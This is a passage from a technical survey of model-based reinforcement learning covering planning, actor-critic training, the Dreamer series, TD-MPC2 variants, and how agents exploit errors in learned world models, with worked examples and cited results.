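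*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that planning at decision time lets behaviour change quickly when the model is accurate. Suppose the payout at R doubles to 20, so that turning right is worth 7.2. Once the model has learned the new payout, a robot that looks two steps ahead can turn right on its next visit. Dreamer has to use imagined rollouts to update first its critic and then its actor.

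*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two approaches in theory and in small grid worlds. Its simplest background planner works out the best policy for the current model, while its simplest decision-time planner makes only one round of improvements to a fixed policy. Background planning does at least as well if the two resulting policies rank in the same order in the model as in the real environment. If the order is reversed, decision-time planning does at least as well, because it relies less on the faulty model. In an experiment where the model was wrong at first and improved with experience, decision-time planning started ahead but background planning overtook it.

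With neural networks, however, Alver and Precup found that decision-time planning did as well as background planning or better, and adapted faster when the task changed. They attribute this to the background planner's critic, which trained partly on simulated steps, some of them wrong, and to the planner's model, which kept producing examples of the old task after the switch. When the critic trained only on simulated steps, it sometimes never reached good performance.

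This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when planning happens, because the planners' critics were also trained on different data. The agents also had no separate actor, and the background planner simulated only one step at a time, so the results provide little direct evidence about Dreamer. They are compatible with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero benefits most from planning during training. MuZero uses search to improve its targets, but those targets start from real states and include real rewards.

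### When the critic evaluates a different policy from the one that acts

TD-MPC2's planner chooses the actions that the agent stores in memory, but its critic learns the value of following the actor. For a recorded step from z to z′, the critic's target is

y = r + γQ(z′, a′), with a′ chosen by the actor

If the actor would choose an action that the planner avoids, the training target depends on the critic's estimate of an action with little or no data. This is a form of the off-policy problem, and experience may not correct errors in that estimate as it usually would.

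Suppose the critic wrongly sets V(R) to 8, so the actor has learned to turn right at the fork. The planner looks two steps ahead, uses the model's correct average reward of 4 instead of the critic's 8, and always turns left. That is the right choice at the fork, but the robot never visits R, so the critic's error is never corrected. Now add a junction earlier in the maze, where one corridor leads to the fork and another, equally long, leads to an exit with a reward of 5. If the plan ends at the fork, its final value is the critic's 7.2, although the robot will get only 4.5. The robot therefore passes up the exit, goes to the fork and turns left again. A robot that followed its actor would have turned right and soon discovered that R was overrated.

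*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this mismatch using a similar toy example. It also compares TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average returns that its actor earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a one-legged hopper with 4 action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with nearly 40. On two tasks with a 61-dimensional humanoid, they were 746% and 2,159% too high. The errors were larger on the tasks with more action dimensions, but four tasks are too few to tell whether the number of dimensions or some other difficulty was the cause.

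Planning gives limited protection from critic errors. In the worst-case analysis by Lin and colleagues, looking H steps ahead reduces the effect of these errors to at most γᴴ⁻¹ times what it would be if the agent followed the critic greedily. For three steps and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%. They also argue that the mismatch between actor and planner can reinforce itself, because critic errors push the actor further from the planner, which leaves the critic with even less relevant data. They acknowledge that their bound on this effect is loose, so the measured errors are stronger evidence.

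### Training the actor to stay close to the planner

TD-M(PC)², the agent that Lin and colleagues built, adds one term to the actor's loss:

L = −E[Q(s, a) − α ln π(a | s) + β ln μ(a | s)]

The average is over actions a that the actor samples. The first two terms reward high estimated values and varied actions, as in TD-MPC2. The new term rewards actions that were likely under μ, the planner's distribution stored with each recorded step. At the fork, μ gives almost no probability to turning right, so the actor shifts towards turning left despite the critic's estimate. The critic's targets then use an action for which the critic has data.

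The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. Across 14 humanoid movement tasks from HumanoidBench, the average return at the end of training was more than twice that of TD-MPC2. On seven hard tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the average gain was slight and came mainly from the dog tasks. The value estimates also became much more accurate on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured them.

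In another test on two tasks, an actor that only imitated the planner, without using the critic's estimates, did almost as well. This suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping the actor close to the planner's actions.

In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train the actor mainly to imitate the planner. They first compared TD-MPC2's planner with its actor used alone. The two performed similarly on a simple running task with a two-legged walker, but on harder running tasks with a humanoid and a dog, the planner did well while the actor did poorly. Their agent, BMPC, therefore trains the actor to match the planner's whole probability distribution over actions.

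Planning again for every training example would be slow, but old plans come from an earlier, weaker agent. BMPC periodically refreshes a small sample of its stored plans and saves the new ones. This lowers the share of examples that need a new plan from 99% or more in earlier methods to 0.8%. BMPC also trains its critic on steps that the current actor takes inside the model, so the critic evaluates the policy that produced its data. Looking one step ahead worked best for computing the critic's training targets, probably because TD-MPC2's model learns to predict only a short way ahead.

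Wang and colleagues report that BMPC learned from fewer interactions than earlier agents across 42 tasks from the Control Suite and HumanoidBench. The advantage was largest in movement tasks with many action dimensions, where BMPC also reached higher final performance. BMPC took about as long to train as TD-MPC2 and used smaller networks.

MuZero's actor learns to imitate its search, which probably explains why removing the search after training reduces performance only slightly on most tasks. TD-MPC2's actor learns only from the critic, so removing the planner greatly reduces performance on the dog and humanoid tasks. How much an agent needs to plan before acting therefore depends partly on whether its actor has learned from earlier plans.

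Imitation alone may not be enough. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) starts from TD-M(PC)² and changes the actor's objective, the critic's target and the value at the end of each plan. It otherwise leaves the world model and the planning procedure unchanged.

### LeCun's blueprint

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an architecture that can act with or without planning. In its reactive mode, a perception module encodes the situation and the actor chooses an action directly from that encoding, as in Dreamer. In its deliberate mode, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost and carries out the first action. LeCun also suggested training the reactive policy to imitate the actions found by deliberation, which is close to what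 MuZero and BMPC do.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed by the designers and measures how bad a state is at that moment, much like a reward function with the sign reversed. The trainable critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. A further module, the configurator, adjusts the other parts for the current task, including the weight of each cost. In Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2, by contrast, the agent must learn to predict rewards before it can score an imagined future. LeCun regards the fixed cost as a way to control what the agent does, although some safety researchers dispute that it would be enough.

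*V-JEPA 2*, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, implements part of this design. They trained an encoder and a predictor on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a model that predicts the effects of a robot arm's actions. To move an object, the robot receives a picture of the desired result. Its planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted latent state is close to the encoding of that picture. The robot carries out the first action, then plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects without any training data from those laboratories.

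This system has the perception module, the world model and the deliberate mode, but no reactive actor, trainable critic or configurator. Its cost function is the distance to the goal picture. For picking and placing, the researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, which partly made up for the lack of a critic that could recognize progress towards a distant goal.

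## Training all three parts together

The actions an agent takes also determine what it can learn next, because the world model trains on the agent's past experience. Most agents in the Dreamer series act and learn in a continuous cycle from the first step. Dreamer 4 instead trains its parts in stages, on recorded human gameplay.

### Dyna

An early agent that ran the whole cycle was Dyna-AHC, from 1990. As Sutton explains in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, it has an actor, a critic and a learned model, and repeats these steps:

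1. Decide whether the next step will be real or imagined.
2. Start from the current state for a real step, or pick any state for an imagined one.
3. Choose an action with the actor, and get the reward and the next state from the environment or from the model.
4. After a real step, update the model.
5. Compute the TD error, then use it to correct the critic and to strengthen or weaken the actor's tendency to take that action.

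The critic and the actor learn from imagined steps in the same way as from real ones. After one real trip to L, the robot can repeat the left turn in its model and raise V(fork) before it returns to the fork.

Sutton tested the agent in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined steps, the agent learned only one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had learned a route from the goal almost back to the start by the end of the second trip, and by the fourth it usually followed the shortest path.

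Dyna-AHC did worse in a second experiment, in which Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. It earned almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps, even with ten imagined steps per real step. Dyna-Q, which replaces the separate actor and critic with one table of Q-values, found the new path after about 800 steps. Sutton doesn't isolate the cause, but a plausible explanation is that the actor was nearly certain of its old route, so it kept running into the new wall and collected little data about anything else.

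### The loop in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 runs a similar loop with neural networks. Hafner and colleagues train the world model, critic and actor at the same time, while the agent interacts with the environment. The agent keeps up to 5 million steps of experience in memory. For each update, it takes 16 sequences of 64 steps, using the newest first and filling the rest of the batch with random older ones. These sequences train the world model and supply the starting points for the imagined rollouts that train the critic and the actor.

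As the encoder learns, the latent states stored in memory go out of date, so DreamerV3 writes fresh ones back each time it trains on a sequence.

The parts pass numbers to one another, but training blocks gradients at several boundaries:

| Quantity | Gradient stops before | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined states and rewards | The world model | Its predictions could change to suit the actor or the critic instead of the environment |
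| λ-return in the critic's loss | The later value estimates inside it | Good later estimates could move towards poor earlier ones |
| Advantage in the actor's loss | The critic | The update could change the value estimates instead of the actions |

For example, suppose V(fork) is still 0 but V(L) is correctly 5, so the target for the fork is 4.5. If the gradient also passed through the target, training would close the gap partly by lowering V(L), even though it was already correct. The two KL losses in the world model similarly each hold a different side fixed.

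The separation is not complete, because training to predict rewards and values also helps shape the latent state.

### Targets that keep moving

Even with these boundaries, each part trains on targets that the other parts keep changing. When the robot switches from tossing a coin to always turning left, V(fork) should rise from 4.05 to 4.5. The target for the corridor one step earlier should then rise from 3.65 to 4.05, although nothing in the maze has changed. If the model also revises its prediction for R, the critic's target changes again, and so does the advantage that the actor learns from.

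The actor's choices determine which examples the world model learns from, whereas ordinary supervised learning uses a fixed set. Suppose an untrained actor turns left on only one visit in 20. After 100 visits, the model has about five examples of L. If it still predicts no reward there, training the actor on imagined rollouts makes left turns even rarer, which leads to the deadlock that Schmidhuber described. A poor early actor can therefore leave the model with too little data about the most rewarding part of the maze.

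Overestimates, by contrast, tend to attract the data that refute them, because the actor goes to overrated places more often.

### How many updates per real step

Designers can choose how much the networks train for each real step. Hafner and colleagues control this with the replay ratio, the number of recorded steps the agent trains on for each new step it collects. A batch of 16 × 64 contains 1,024 steps, so a replay ratio of 32 means one update for every 32 new steps. In Atari, where the agent repeats each action for four frames, that is one update every 128 frames.

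Higher ratios of training to interaction improved DreamerV3's performance and reduced the number of interactions it needed on the two tasks used to compare ratios, the survival game Crafter and a DeepMind Lab task. But they require more computation, and there is a risk that the networks train heavily on a small early sample. If R gives a reward on each of the robot's first three visits, which happens about 6% of the time, the model may predict a reward of 10 every time. One update before the next visit would hardly affect the actor, but a thousand could make it almost certain to turn right.

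Long training on changing targets can also cause a loss of plasticity, where a network learns new things more slowly. The agent may then make little use of good new data. A common remedy is to reset some of the network's layers periodically and let them relearn from stored experience. Higher ratios helped DreamerV3 on two tasks, but they might not keep helping if raised indefinitely.

### A fast critic and a slow actor

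Mathematicians have studied the moving targets mainly in agents with two learners. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed algorithms with two time scales, in which the critic learns faster than the actor. If αₜ is the size of the critic's step at time t and βₜ the size of the actor's, then

βₜ / αₜ → 0 as t grows

For example, with αₜ = 1/t^0.6 and βₜ = 1/t, the critic's step size is about 6 times the actor's after 100 updates and 250 times after a million. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this helps because the critic can catch up with each small change in the policy, so the actor always learns from approximately correct values.

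A fast critic must also be able to represent what the actor needs. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show that how the actor is parameterized determines which features the critic should have. In the one-parameter actor from the fork, the derivative of ln π was 0.5 for a left turn and −0.5 for a right turn. If the critic's only feature is this derivative, multiplied by a weight w, the best fit to the true values of 4.5 and 3.6 is w = 0.9, so the critic values the turns at +0.45 and −0.45. These are poor estimates of the return, but the actor's average update is still 0.225, the same as the true values would give, because the critic's remaining error does not affect the direction in which the actor can move.

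The order of speeds matters less than this explanation suggests. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the actor fast and the critic slow, so that the actor always chooses nearly the best action under the current values. The reversed algorithm also converges when the values are stored in a table, and it performed about as well as the usual one in experiments.

Updating the actor and critic on separate time scales makes convergence easier to prove, but practical implementations rarely do this, according to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026). Many agents instead update both at similar rates, which is harder to analyse because the two learners depend so strongly on each other. This can be efficient, with the number of samples growing as 1/ε² for an error of ε, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. But Panda and Bhatnagar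 (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, point out that such algorithms are not guaranteed to be stable in the long run. Their own method achieves the same 1/ε² growth while keeping the rates separate.

Recent papers also give guarantees for a finite amount of training. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that the actor's parameters enter a safe region by a certain time and stay there. The bound applies to a linear critic, which computes a weighted sum of fixed features.

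DreamerV3 is far from meeting these conditions. It uses a single learning rate of 0.00004 for all its networks, its critic is a deep network, and a third learner, the world model, generates the data for the other two. The theory explains why the parts might keep adjusting to each other without converging, but the evidence that DreamerV3 usually avoids this is experimental.

### Making the actor and the critic agree

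While the actor lags behind the critic, the two can rank actions differently. At the fork, the critic may already value left at 4.5 and right at 3.6 while the actor still turns right four times in five. *Policy-value concordance for deep actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithms* (Buro, 2024) proposes an extra training signal that encourages the actor to rank actions in the same order as the critic. Buro hypothesises that agents would then need less real data to reach comparable performance.

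The signal can help only to the extent that the critic's ranking is correct. If the critic wrongly estimates V(R) as 8, agreement makes the robot go right sooner. TD-M(PC)² and BMPC address a different disagreement, between the actor and the planner, and move the actor towards actions that the agent has tried.

### Exploring where the model is uncertain

The agent can escape an underestimate only by trying actions that look bad. DreamerV3's entropy bonus encourages this, and its actor also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its probabilities. With two actions, each keeps a probability of at least 0.5%, so the robot would try a neglected turn about once in 200 visits. That may be enough at a single fork. If a reward lay behind three neglected turns in a row, the robot would reach it about once in 8 million attempts.

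Sutton added a more directed method to Dyna-Q. The resulting agent, Dyna-Q+, gives each action a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried it:

Q(s, a) moves towards r + ε√n + γV(s′)

Here n is the number of steps since the last real attempt. In the earlier deadlock example, the left turn looks worth 2.7 and the right turn 3.6. With ε = 0.1, and counting only the bonus for the turn itself, the left turn looks better than the right after 81 steps without an attempt. The robot then collects the reward of 5 at L, and the model improves. Because Dyna-Q+ also applies the bonus in imagined steps, it can plan a route to a place it hasn't visited for a long time.

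When Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze after 3,000 steps, only Dyna-Q+ found it. The checking that let it find the shortcut had slightly lowered its rate of reward until then, because the actions it checked were no better. In a maze that never changes, the checking would keep lowering the rate of reward for as long as the agent ran.

Time since the last visit is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. Plan2Explore, a 2020 agent with a Dreamer-style world model, instead trains several small networks to predict the features of the next observation, and rewards the actor for reaching imagined states where their predictions differ. This lets the actor seek out unfamiliar places before it has visited them. The agent first explores without a task reward, and designers can later use the resulting model to train an actor for a particular task.

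Rewarding disagreement has an advantage over rewarding prediction errors. The payouts at R are random, so individual predictions there will always be wrong, and a robot rewarded for errors would keep returning. But networks with enough data on R all predict an average payout near 4. Three such networks might predict 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, with a variance of 0.007, while their predictions for the unfamiliar L are 2, 5 and 8, with a variance of 6. A robot rewarded for disagreement would therefore go left. STEVE also measures disagreement, but it gives less weight to targets on which its networks disagree. Neither method can detect an error that all the networks share.

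### What DreamerV3 achieved

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight groups of tasks, including 57 Atari games, 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, 16 games with randomly generated levels, and simulated robots. It outperformed PPO, a widely used model-free agent, in every group. It did better than MuZero on Atari with much less computation, and outperformed two model-free agents in DeepMind Lab that trained on ten times as much experience. But EfficientZero, a more complex agent that uses tree search, kept the best published result on the version of Atari that allows only about two hours of play.

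The networks' loss weights, learning rate and discount factor were the same throughout, but the researchers varied the replay ratio from 32 to 1,024 to match each benchmark's budget and used a smaller model for the robot tasks. "Fixed settings" therefore means that nobody had to tune the learning algorithm for each task, even though the amount of training per step varied.

In the hardest test of the online loop, DreamerV3 had to find a diamond in Minecraft, which requires gathering wood, making tools, mining iron and digging deep underground. It started with no human examples and received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items along the way. It trained for 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play, which took nine days on one graphics processor. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, while none of the three model-free agents in the comparison did.

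But at the end of training, only 0.4% of episodes yielded a diamond. The two results are compatible because an episode lasted at most 36,000 steps, so each agent played at least 2,700 episodes, and a steady rate of 0.4% would produce about 11 successes. The rate was lower earlier in training, but an agent needed only one success to count as having found a diamond. DreamerV3 can discover the whole sequence without help, but it doesn't carry it out reliably. Its success rate was still rising when training stopped.

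### Dreamer 4 trains in stages

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds without playing Minecraft during training. Its data are 2,541 hours of play by paid human players, with a record of their mouse and keyboard actions. The model has 2 billion parameters, ten times as many as the DreamerV3 that played Minecraft. Training has three phases:

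1. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters learns to compress the video. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters then learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions.
2. The researchers add an actor and a reward predictor to the transformer. The actor learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, while the transformer continues to learn to predict video.
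3. The transformer and the reward predictor stay fixed. The actor and a new critic train on imagined rollouts that start from recorded play.

Half of the sequences in the second phase show players completing one of the tasks. The actor imitates only these, while the transformer learns to predict frames only from an unselected sample. If it also learned from the successes, its predictions would be too optimistic. Suppose that, in the fork example, half the recorded visits to R came from an ordinary sample and half from a sample of successes. Then 70% of the recorded visits would lead to a payout instead of 40%, and the right turn would appear to be worth 6.3.

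In the third phase, Dreamer 4 replaces REINFORCE with an objective called PMPO. It sorts the imagined steps into a set D⁺, where the advantage was zero or more, and a set D⁻, where it was negative. The actor then minimizes

L = 0.5 · mean over D⁻ of ln π(a | s) − 0.5 · mean over D⁺ of ln π(a | s) + 0.3 · mean KL[π ‖ π_prior]

The first two terms use only the sign of the advantage, making the actions in D⁻ less likely and those in D⁺ more likely. When the robot tossed a coin at the fork, a lucky reward at R had an advantage of 4.95 and a left turn 0.45, so REINFORCE gave the lucky reward 11 times as much weight. PMPO weights them equally, and doesn't need to normalise returns across tasks. However, it can make an action that often does slightly better than expected more likely than one that occasionally does much better, even if the second has the higher average return.

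The last term keeps the actor close to π_prior, a fixed copy of the actor that imitated the players. This matters more here than in DreamerV3, because this agent can't test an unfamiliar action in the real game.

Hafner and colleagues evaluated each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
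|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation starting from Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Imitation starting from Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Full Dreamer 4, with imagined training | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The world model therefore helped both by learning to predict video, which gave the actor a better starting point than either alternative, and by allowing imagined training, which improved on imitation. The gain from imagined training was largest for the later items. The full agent took 13.3 minutes on average to make an iron pickaxe, compared with 17.0 before imagined training. The diamond rate of 0.7% is less certain because the agent got a diamond in only seven episodes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

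Other tests changed the design of the world model. Together, the changes reduced a measure of the difference between generated and real video from 306 to 57 and made the model fast enough to run in real time. With action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings, the model achieved at least 85% of the improvement in prediction that came from labeling all of them.

Dreamer 4's 0.7% is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%:

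| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Input | Small images and a list of items held | Larger images only |
| Crafting | Single commands | Mouse and keyboard |
| Episode length | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Guidance during evaluation | None | A fixed list of tasks to complete in order |

Dreamer 4 had human examples, more time and a list of intermediate tasks, but also harder controls and less information about its inventory.

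### What staged training removes and what it risks

Once the third phase begins, the latent states, the predictions and the rewards no longer change. The actor and the critic still affect each other's targets, but a poor actor can't spoil the model's data, and an untrained robot doesn't have to act in the real world. According to Oh, staged training is often more stable and easier to interpret, while joint training lets the latent states adapt to the agent's behaviour. In an earlier staged agent that Ha and Schmidhuber built in 2018, each part stayed fixed after its own training, so the latent states could not adapt to the task. Dreamer 4 reduces this problem by continuing to train the transformer in its second phase. Training the whole transformer in the third phase as well brought only small further gains.

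The main risk is that nothing corrects the model afterwards. Suppose the recorded players almost always turned left, and the model wrongly predicts an average payout of 8 at R. DreamerV3's actor would go to R, and the real payouts it collected there would correct the error, but Dreamer 4's actor visits R only in imagination during the third phase. The penalty for departing from the players' behaviour makes the actor less likely to turn right, which helps when the model is wrong about R but hurts if R really is better.

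Dreamer 4's world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and the items in its imagined inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective online data in future, which would restore part of the loop between acting and model training.

Agents from 2026 don't consistently use the staged design. R2-Dreamer still trains its parts jointly, while DiffDreamer keeps its drone simulator fixed and continues to train its model of the gates.

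## How the actor exploits errors in the world model

An actor that trains inside a fixed world model can learn behaviour that works only in that model. This happened in one experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), where the staged agent played a scene from the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An encoder and a recurrent network learned to imitate the game from 10,000 rounds of random play, and the actor then trained entirely inside the imitation.

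In early experiments, the actor learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the actor could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the actor received the network's hidden state as input, which helped it find movements that manipulated the imagined game. Dreamer's actor also receives its model's memory as input.

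This agent had no critic. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the actor's 1,088 parameters to increase survival time in the model. Learning such tricks, which researchers call model exploitation, therefore requires only an inaccurate model and an optimiser.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model more random. At each step, the model predicts several possible next codes, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the sampled codes vary. They trained an actor at each of five temperatures and tested each actor in 100 rounds of the real game.

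| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the actors trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than chance, despite nearly perfect scores in the model. Randomness in the model probably helps because a trick that depends on an exact sequence of imagined states stops working when those states vary. Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from, which may explain the lower score at a temperature of 1.30.

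Exploitation explains only part of the gap between the score in the model and the real score at low temperatures. At 0.10, the model never switched from predicting no fireball to predicting one, so the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The actor could not learn to dodge, but it had not found a way to exploit the model either. Finding the best temperature also required real games, because the score in the model was highest where the real score was lowest.

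### Why optimisation finds the errors

Training favours the actions with the highest predicted return. A prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model is wrong. The training signal is the same in both cases, so the actor can learn to exploit the model's errors without detecting them.

Suppose the robot compares several plans that are all really worth 4, and the model's errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans will have a predicted value of about 5.5 on average. This rises to 6.5 with 100 plans and 7.2 with 1,000, although the robot still gets 4. A more thorough search therefore widens the gap between the predicted and actual values.

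The critic's overestimation comes from the same selection effect. A world model adds a further problem because the actor's choices also determine which states the rollout visits. The rollout can reach states unlike any in the recorded data, where the model's errors are usually larger. A model can therefore be accurate on average over its training data and still be badly wrong in the states the actor learns to reach. Some safety researchers make a related argument about plans that would fool the critic.

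### One-step errors, accumulated errors and false values

The simplest error is a wrong prediction one step from a real state. For example, if the model wrongly predicts an average reward of 8 at R, an imagined rollout that starts at R is wrong from its first step.

Over longer rollouts, errors also accumulate. If every step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after k steps is

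eₖ = ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

If each step adds a new error of 1 centimetre, the predicted position after 15 steps is off by about 5 centimetres when L = 0.8, 15 centimetres when L = 1 and 72 centimetres when L = 1.2. A one-step accuracy that is good enough in one environment can therefore be useless in another.

The critic can also assign a false value to an imagined state. Suppose the model predicts that a right turn takes the robot inside the wall between two rooms. The robot can never be there, so no real reward has trained the critic's value for that position. That value depends on the critic's initial weights and on the values of similar states. If it is 8, the right turn appears to be worth 7.2. Turning right would give the model the data to correct its prediction, but no real visit can correct the critic's value for that position.

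In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) use the term "hallucinated values" for the values of imagined states that the agent can't reach in the real environment. They tested the effect of these values in Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid with a reward at the goal and a border that the agent cannot enter. They gave the agents a model that wrongly allowed imagined steps into the border, and set every initial value to 1. Agents that updated the values of real states towards those of imagined states learned to head for the border, and soon almost stopped collecting rewards.

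The alternative was a model that runs backwards. It starts from a real state and predicts an earlier state and action that could have led there. The agent then updates the value of the imagined earlier state using the predicted rewards and the value of the real state, so every training target uses the value of a state that the agent has visited. Agents that used such a model found the goal in Borderworld despite the flaw.

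The researchers designed Borderworld to produce the problem, so their tests on three standard tasks are better evidence that it matters elsewhere. With models learned from 100,000 recorded steps, the backward design that combined several predicted rewards did best on all three. The designs that relied on the values of imagined states did worse than Q-learning without a model on two of the tasks, but most of them did better than Q-learning on the third, Cartpole. Letting the models keep learning during the task narrowed the differences in Cartpole, but the backward design kept its lead in the other two.

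These agents had no separate actor, and their critics were linear. Backward models also have the weakness that their predictions go out of date as the policy changes, because the policy affects which state probably came before. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this by collecting the model's initial data with a fixed policy.

Wong suspects that false values also hurt a Dreamer variant that kept only the highest-scoring imagined branches. Each branch's score combined the critic's value with a bonus for uncertainty. Two versions averaged −53.8 and −26.8 in the chase game, compared with −9.2 for the ordinary agent. Early in training, a noisy critic overrates some unrealistic futures, and this pruning keeps them. Wong inferred the cause from the poor results and did not measure the critic's errors.

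### A limit on the gap between predicted and real returns

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a limit on how far a policy's return in the model, Ĵ, can be from its real return, J:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + [γL_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))] · ε_dyn

Here ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action, and ε_dyn is the largest error in the predicted next state. The Lipschitz constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the actor's action can change per unit change in their inputs. If L_f = 0.5, for instance, taking the same action in two states that are 1 apart leads to next states at most 0.5 apart.

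The first term is the discounted sum of the reward errors. The second accounts for the imagined state drifting away from the real one. The actor responds to the wrong state with a different action, so each step can multiply the existing error by L_f(1 + L_π), and the model then adds a new error of up to ε_dyn.

With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 1, the coefficient of the reward error is 1/0.1 = 10. If L_f = 0.5, the multiplier for old errors is 1, so they never fade, and the coefficient of the dynamics error is 1.8/(0.1 × 0.1) = 180. If L_f = 0.25, old errors halve at every step, and the coefficient of the dynamics error falls to 1.8/(0.1 × 0.55), or about 33. For a reward error of 0.1 and a dynamics error of 0.01, the limit is 2.8 when L_f = 0.5 and 1.33 when L_f = 0.25.

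Because the formula uses the largest errors rather than the average ones, it also holds for the policies an optimiser is likely to find. If the gap is at most 2.8 for every allowed policy, the policy that looks best in the model can be at most 5.6 worse than the best allowed policy. But researchers usually cannot measure a neural network's largest error over all states, and its error on recorded data may be far smaller.

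The result also assumes an environment without randomness and requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, so in the example L_f must be below 0.56. If differences between states persist (L_f = 1), the condition holds only for an actor that hardly reacts to them, with L_π below 0.11. Designers could try to learn latent states that give smaller constants, but Timor and colleagues caution that this might increase the dynamics error.

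The inequality held in all 525 tests, 150 of them in synthetic environments and 375 on a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The limit was a median of about 65 times the actual gap overall, 29 times on the control problem and 286 times in the synthetic environments. However, at least one test in each group came within 0.1% of the limit, so dividing the formula by 65 would not give a valid bound. The formula is more useful for showing which errors can grow than for predicting how much return a particular agent will lose.

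In another synthetic environment, ten times as much data reduced the reward error by a factor of about 9 but the dynamics error by a factor of only about 1.3. These figures depend on the networks and the environment, but predicting one reward is easier than predicting a whole state. The dynamics error, which has the larger coefficient, may therefore also be harder to reduce.

### Random errors average out, but bias does not

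Timor and colleagues also analysed how REINFORCE copes with imperfect rewards when the dynamics are correct. If the reward errors are random, independent and zero on average, the average gradient stays correct. The extra variance shrinks in proportion to the number of rollouts, K. A systematic bias is different. The average squared error of the gradient is then

Var/K + ‖∇B‖²

where Var is the variance of the gradient from one rollout, and B is the total bias the actor can expect to collect along its path. More rollouts reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged.

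If the predicted reward at R is randomly 2 or 6, averaging enough rollouts will give the correct value of 3.6 for the right turn. But if the predictions average 8, more rollouts only bring the estimate closer to the false value of 7.2. A bias does no harm when the actor's choices don't affect it. For example, adding 2 to the predicted reward in both rooms raises the value of turning left to 6.3 and of turning right to 5.4, so left is still ahead by 0.9.

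A trained reward predictor makes the same error whenever it receives the same state and action. By this definition its errors are mostly bias.

### Short rollouts from real states

Stopping each rollout early limits accumulated errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this in an agent called MBPO. The agent picks real states from memory, runs the current actor in the model for k steps from each one, and stores the imagined steps. SAC then trains its actor and critic on them, with 20 to 40 updates per real step. Because the starting states come from all stages of the task, the agent can learn a long task without long rollouts.

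Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the real return, equal to the return from these rollouts minus 2r_max times a penalty, where r_max is the largest reward. After combining two of its terms, the penalty is

γᵏε_π / (1 − γ)² + kε_m / (1 − γ)

Here ε_π measures how much the current actor differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current actor. Longer rollouts follow the current actor for more steps, which reduces the first term but adds model error. With γ = 0.9, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the penalty falls from 10 without a model to 8.3 at seven steps, then rises. If ε_m is above 0.1, the best rollout length is zero.

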